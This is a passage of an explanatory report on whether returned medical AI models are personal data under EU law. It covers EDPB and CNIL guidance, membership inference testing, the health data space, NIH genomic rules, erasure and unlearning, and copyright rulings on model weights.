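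A small gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data doesn't prove that the model won't leak. Models can leak without overfitting, and a gap averaged over thousands of patients can be close to zero even when the model has memorised a few patients' records. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the ratio of the loss on new data to the loss on training data gives an earlier warning, but this ratio is also an average, so it can miss those few records too.

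Brännvall and colleagues propose using such signs to decide how much testing a model needs. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to release a regression with a handful of coefficients. The model was trained on several thousand patients and is almost as accurate on new patients as on those. The hospital argues that it can skip the attacks, and Brännvall and colleagues leave open whether it is right. Skipping them is probably fine for most such models, but someone should first check that no coefficient depends on a single patient, as one did in the earlier example of the rare condition.

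## Is a returned model personal data, and what do the rules allow?

The hospital can use a test to estimate how much a model leaks, but it also has to know how much leakage the law allows. In the European Union, this depends largely on whether the model's weights are personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

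If the weights are not personal data, the GDPR does not restrict how the startup runs, changes or sells the model. If they are personal data, the hospital transfers patients' data when it sends the file. It then needs a legal basis and, because the data concern health, one of the GDPR's exemptions for sensitive data.

The startup takes on duties too. According to *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), guidance from CNIL, the French data protection authority, the startup must make sure its use of the model is lawful, inform the patients, let them exercise their rights and keep the model secure. It may not know who the patients are, which makes some of these duties hard to carry out. A clinic that buys the tumour finder has similar duties.

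The hospital can still release a model that is personal data, but only under certain conditions. The GDPR covers the training whether or not the model is personal data, because the training uses patients' scans.

### Whether weights can be personal data at all

*Algorithms that Remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) argues that the law might classify some models as personal data, because membership inference and model inversion can recover information about the training data. Patients could then have rights over the model itself. Nolte, Finck and Meding argued in 2025 that a large language model that memorises personal data can itself be personal data, and that its developers' duties continue when they publish it on a site such as Hugging Face.

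Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite position in a discussion paper of July 2024. It held that a language model contains no personal data because it stores only mathematical relationships between tokens. On this view, people have rights over the inputs and outputs of a service built on the model, but not over the weights. This argument is hard to reconcile with the extraction experiments. Cooper and colleagues extracted a nearly exact copy of a novel from Llama 3.1 70B, which also stores only relationships between tokens.

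In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree on common positions, whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and the authorities have to judge each model separately.

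Some models are personal data by design, such as one fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that person. For a model with another purpose, such as finding tumours, the Board set two conditions. The likelihood that anyone could extract the training patients' data directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood that anyone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. Both assessments must consider all the means that the hospital or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the conditions have to hold for every person in the training data, so a good average result on a membership inference test isn't enough.

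The opinion also matters to a startup that receives a model the hospital had no right to train. If the model still contains personal data, the authorities should consider whether the startup checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a violation. If the model is anonymous, the hospital's violation should not affect the startup's use of it, so the startup has its own reason to ask for evidence that the model is anonymous.

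### Anonymous for the startup, but not for everyone

Whether someone can identify a patient depends on who is trying. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* explain whose abilities count. They are still a draft, which the EDPB adopted in July 2026 for public consultation until 30 October.

The draft follows the EU's Court of Justice in holding that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. In one example, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The institute decides for itself what to do with them, so the question is whether the institute could identify the patients. Applied to a returned model, the draft's reasoning gives roughly these results:

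| What the startup does with the model | Whose ability to identify patients counts |
|---|---|
| Runs it only on the hospital's behalf | The hospital's |
| Runs it on its own secured machines, for its own purposes | The startup's, and that of anyone likely to get a copy |
| Sells it inside software for clinics and insurers | The startup's and its customers' |
| Publishes the weights | Anyone's |

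The third case applies when the startup is reasonably likely to pass the model on and nobody can rule out that a customer is able to identify patients. The model is then personal data for that transfer and, indirectly, for the startup as well. For example, a customer might be an insurer that holds scans from old claims and could use them to run membership inference on the model. A startup that sells its model may therefore be handling personal data even if it cannot identify anyone itself.

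Under the draft, a method of identification does not count if it is impossible, if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or if the law forbids it and the people concerned can be expected to obey. The hospital can forbid the startup by contract to attack the model, but the EDPB does not treat this as a prohibition by law and accepts it only as a supplement to technical protection. It also cautions against relying on a recipient's lack of motive, which is hard to prove and can change. A recipient's lack of skill is not enough either if it could easily hire someone with the skill. The EDPB adds that time and cost rarely rule out the known techniques, and it expects AI agents to reduce both.

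Still, the risk does not have to be zero. In another example, a research institute keeps a table of patient data on well-protected systems but assumes that it could leak to hackers. To find a patient's diagnosis, an attacker would have to know that the patient was in the table. The institute reasons that nobody likely to obtain the table would know this, and that the table does not reveal it. A hospital could not use this reasoning for a model vulnerable to membership inference, because the attacker could learn from the model that the patient was in the training data.

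Anonymous data can also become personal again if a better attack or a leaked database makes identification likely, and whoever controls their use is accountable from then on. A startup that received an anonymous model could become responsible for personal data without having changed anything. The Board recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment, but the hospital can't recall the file if a reassessment finds that the model is no longer anonymous.

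### Comparing models with and without one patient

The draft's three tests are whether anyone can isolate a person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about that person. If any of these is possible, the model isn't automatically personal data, but it needs further analysis. Most models contain no separate records to isolate or link, so inference is usually the main concern.

A medical model is supposed to make inferences about people, so the draft has to separate harmless inferences from harmful ones. Its test is whether the inference relies on the person's own data or could come from general knowledge. One way to tell is to compare the results of training with and without that person's records.

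Suppose an insurer uses the returned model to estimate John Smith's chance of having a certain disease and gets 62%. If a model trained on everyone except Smith gives 61%, the insurer has learned about people like Smith. If it gives 4%, the estimate comes from Smith's own record, and the returned model fails the check. One pair of models is weak evidence, because training is partly random and two models can differ even when trained on the same data, so the hospital would need many of each kind.

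Feldman's measure of memorisation makes the same comparison, and differential privacy limits how large the difference can be. A hospital might argue that an epsilon of 1 makes the risk insignificant. But the draft doesn't mention differential privacy, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said which values of epsilon are small enough.

An attack that works against only one person still counts, but the attacker must be able to tell which person. In the Board's example, someone infers the salaries of everyone in a large organisation and gets one right but can't tell which one, and this does not violate the rule. The attacker needs only enough confidence to treat the person differently, not certainty. An insurer who would refuse cover at a 50% chance of disease may have enough. The draft's position is therefore closer to that of the researchers who worry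 about the most exposed patients than to that of the critics who dismiss an attack unless its results are nearly certain.

One exposed patient can also change the status of the rest of the data. If a dataset mixes anonymous and personal data and its holder does not treat the parts separately, all of it counts as containing personal data. Nobody can remove one patient from a model's weights the way a table's owner can delete a risky row.

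### How the French authority would assess a model

CNIL's guidance turns these principles into a procedure. Anyone who trains a model on personal data should analyse its status and keep the documentation ready for inspection. The analysis starts with warning signs:

- names, faces, exact dates of birth or other identifying details in the training data
- rare records and duplicates
- many parameters for the amount of data
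- overfitting
- training without a guarantee such as differential privacy
- fine-tuning on personal data
- a model that generates content similar to its training data
- published attacks that worked on similar models

A hospital that fine-tunes an image network on its patients' scans would find several of these warning signs. Sometimes one is enough to require testing. In one of CNIL's examples, a model predicts lung cancer risk from patients' locations, medical history and habits, and a few areas have hardly any patients. Someone might use the model's scores to learn whether a patient in one of those areas has cancer, so the developer has to test the model by attacking it. A model with no warning signs may still need testing.

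CNIL recommends trying the easiest attacks first, then harder ones. When an attack succeeds, the developer identifies which kinds of personal data it exposed. The developer may then stop testing, on the assumption that the other kinds in the training data are exposed too.

Under a second route in the guidance, the provider of a model that isn't anonymous can build it into a system that prevents extraction. Use of that system may then fall outside the GDPR with respect to the training data, but the provider must always test the system with attacks. This route suits query access, where the hospital would still hold personal data in the weights but the startup, which only sends queries, might not. The scans the startup sends are themselves personal data. With returned weights, the startup could build such a system itself, but it would first have to receive the model as personal data. CNIL has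 promised separate guidance on what suppliers must do in that case.

### A stricter rule for European health data

The GDPR lets the hospital send personal data if it meets the conditions, but the European Health Data Space will require researchers who reuse health records to work in secure environments with stricter rules for downloads. Under Article 73(2), as Brännvall and colleagues describe it, a health data access body must check everything that users ask to download and may release only non-personal data. A model that might reveal a patient therefore has to stay in the secure environment, as Foresight does, even if the developers have a strong legal basis for using it.

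The access body will therefore have to decide whether a set of weights is anonymous, but the Board's draft guidelines do not discuss secure environments or release reviews. Brännvall and colleagues suggest that the assessment should depend on where the model is going. If a known recipient will keep it under controls like those of the secure environment, the access body could consider only what that recipient can do. If the recipient will publish it or pass it on, the access body should assume that anyone might attack it. This is their reading of the draft, not settled law, but it would give a startup that keeps the model on its own servers a better chance of having the weights judged anonymous than one that ships the model to customers.

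The records may be anonymous to developers working inside the environment, because the facility controls what they can see and which outside data they can import. At their own office, they may have far more information and computing power, so the model needs a new assessment there. A questionnaire like Findata's would hardly be enough to show that the risk is insignificant for every patient.

### The American rule for genomic data

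The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research and controls access to large collections of genetic data. Researchers who want this data sign an agreement not to pass it on. NIH's notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (28 March 2025) extends this restriction to generative models developed with controlled-access human genomic data. It classifies these models, including their parameters, as "data derivatives", regardless of how much they leak.

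A team can still train a generative model if NIH approves the use. But it can share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and it has to give the model up when the project closes, though it may ask to renew an expiring project to keep using the model. A startup without approval cannot receive the model, even if the team trained it with strong differential privacy and every attack on it failed.

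This is easy to apply because nobody has to measure anything, but like Vivli's list, it depends more on the type of model than on the risk. The new classification names only generative models. A classifier that predicts a disease from someone's genes can leak training data too, and researchers would have to work out whether the agreement's general ban on sharing derivatives covers such a model.

In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (May 2025), NIH described the rule as a pause and asked for advice on preventing leakage. Comments closed on 16 July 2025. NIH does not seem to have issued the guidance that would end the pause, so the restrictions probably still apply.

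A broader draft policy that NIH (2025) published in December would require controlled access for many kinds of human data, including genomic data, personal health data and images of the head. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still showed the draft as under consideration in late November 2026.

One proposal in the draft, on imputation servers, resembles query access. An imputation server fills gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing them with a reference collection. The user uploads data and gets results back without receiving the collection. NIH doesn't let researchers build such servers from its controlled data. It is considering allowing them if the operators protect the reference data against attacks and meet NIH's security standards, and if NIH or another federal agency funds or runs the server.

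### When a patient asks for erasure after delivery

Suppose that, a year after the startup received the tumour model, a patient withdraws consent and asks the hospital to erase their data. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions such as when erasure would seriously impair scientific research. The hospital can delete the patient's scans from its own collection. What it must do about the model again depends on whether the model is personal data.

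If the weights are anonymous, they contain nothing for the patient to have erased. If they are personal data, the hospital generally has to tell the startup about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and the patient can also ask the startup directly. The Board's draft guidelines expressly give no guidance on the laws that require erasure. Nobody has yet settled whether the startup would have to retrain the model, adjust it or delete it.

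The hospital may be unable to tell whether this patient's data are in the weights. A test across thousands of patients is weak evidence about any one of them, as Brännvall and colleagues note in a similar scenario. If the hospital has since deleted the training data, it can't train a comparison model without the patient. Under the draft, the hospital can then argue that whatever the model reveals about the patient could have come from general knowledge.

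Unlearning, the removal of one person's influence from a trained model, is the obvious technical remedy. The hospital could avoid retraining the whole model by dividing its patients into ten groups beforehand and training a separate part of the model on each. It would then have to retrain only one part to remove a patient's influence, although each part would have learned from fewer patients.

But unlearning produces a new file and leaves the old one unchanged. The startup still has the weights it received, in its product, its backups and its customers' software. It may also have fine-tuned the model or distilled a smaller one from it, and those versions would need separate treatment. A contract can require the startup to install the new model and destroy every copy of the old one, but the hospital can't check that it has done so.

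Every copy of the model already has any protection the hospital applied during training. If the hospital used differential privacy with a low epsilon, the model is close to what it would have been without the patient's data. Brännvall and colleagues leave open whether this protection, with a test before release, is better than unlearning followed by a new test, and they leave it to lawyers to decide whether either would satisfy a request for erasure.

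### Do weights contain copies of protected works?

Courts have faced the similar question in copyright law of whether a model's weights contain copies of the works in its training data. If they do, a company that hands over the weights may be distributing those copies. This could affect the startup even if no patient's data leak, because the licensed base model was probably trained on other people's photographs or texts.

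In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled on a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, which manages rights for composers and songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the memorised lyrics were in the model's parameters and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the model stores them only as numbers. It rejected OpenAI's argument that its models learn patterns from their training data and do not store particular texts. It also held that the exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for analysis, did not cover memorisation.

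The High Court in London reached a different result a week earlier in a case about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty Images, a photo agency, had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the UK. It still argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy. But she found that Stable Diffusion was not one, because it did not store or reproduce Getty's images.

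The two courts applied different laws to different evidence. In Munich, the model had reproduced the lyrics almost unchanged. Extraction experiments show that a model can memorise one book almost completely and hardly any of another, so neither ruling settles what a court would find in a different model.

A hospital could not rely on the London ruling to argue that its own model is anonymous, because copyright protects an author's expression, whereas data protection law covers the information itself. A text model that reveals a patient's diagnosis in new wording may disclose personal data without copying any protected text.

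Both judgments came from courts of first instance. The Munich ruling was open to appeal, and the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy.
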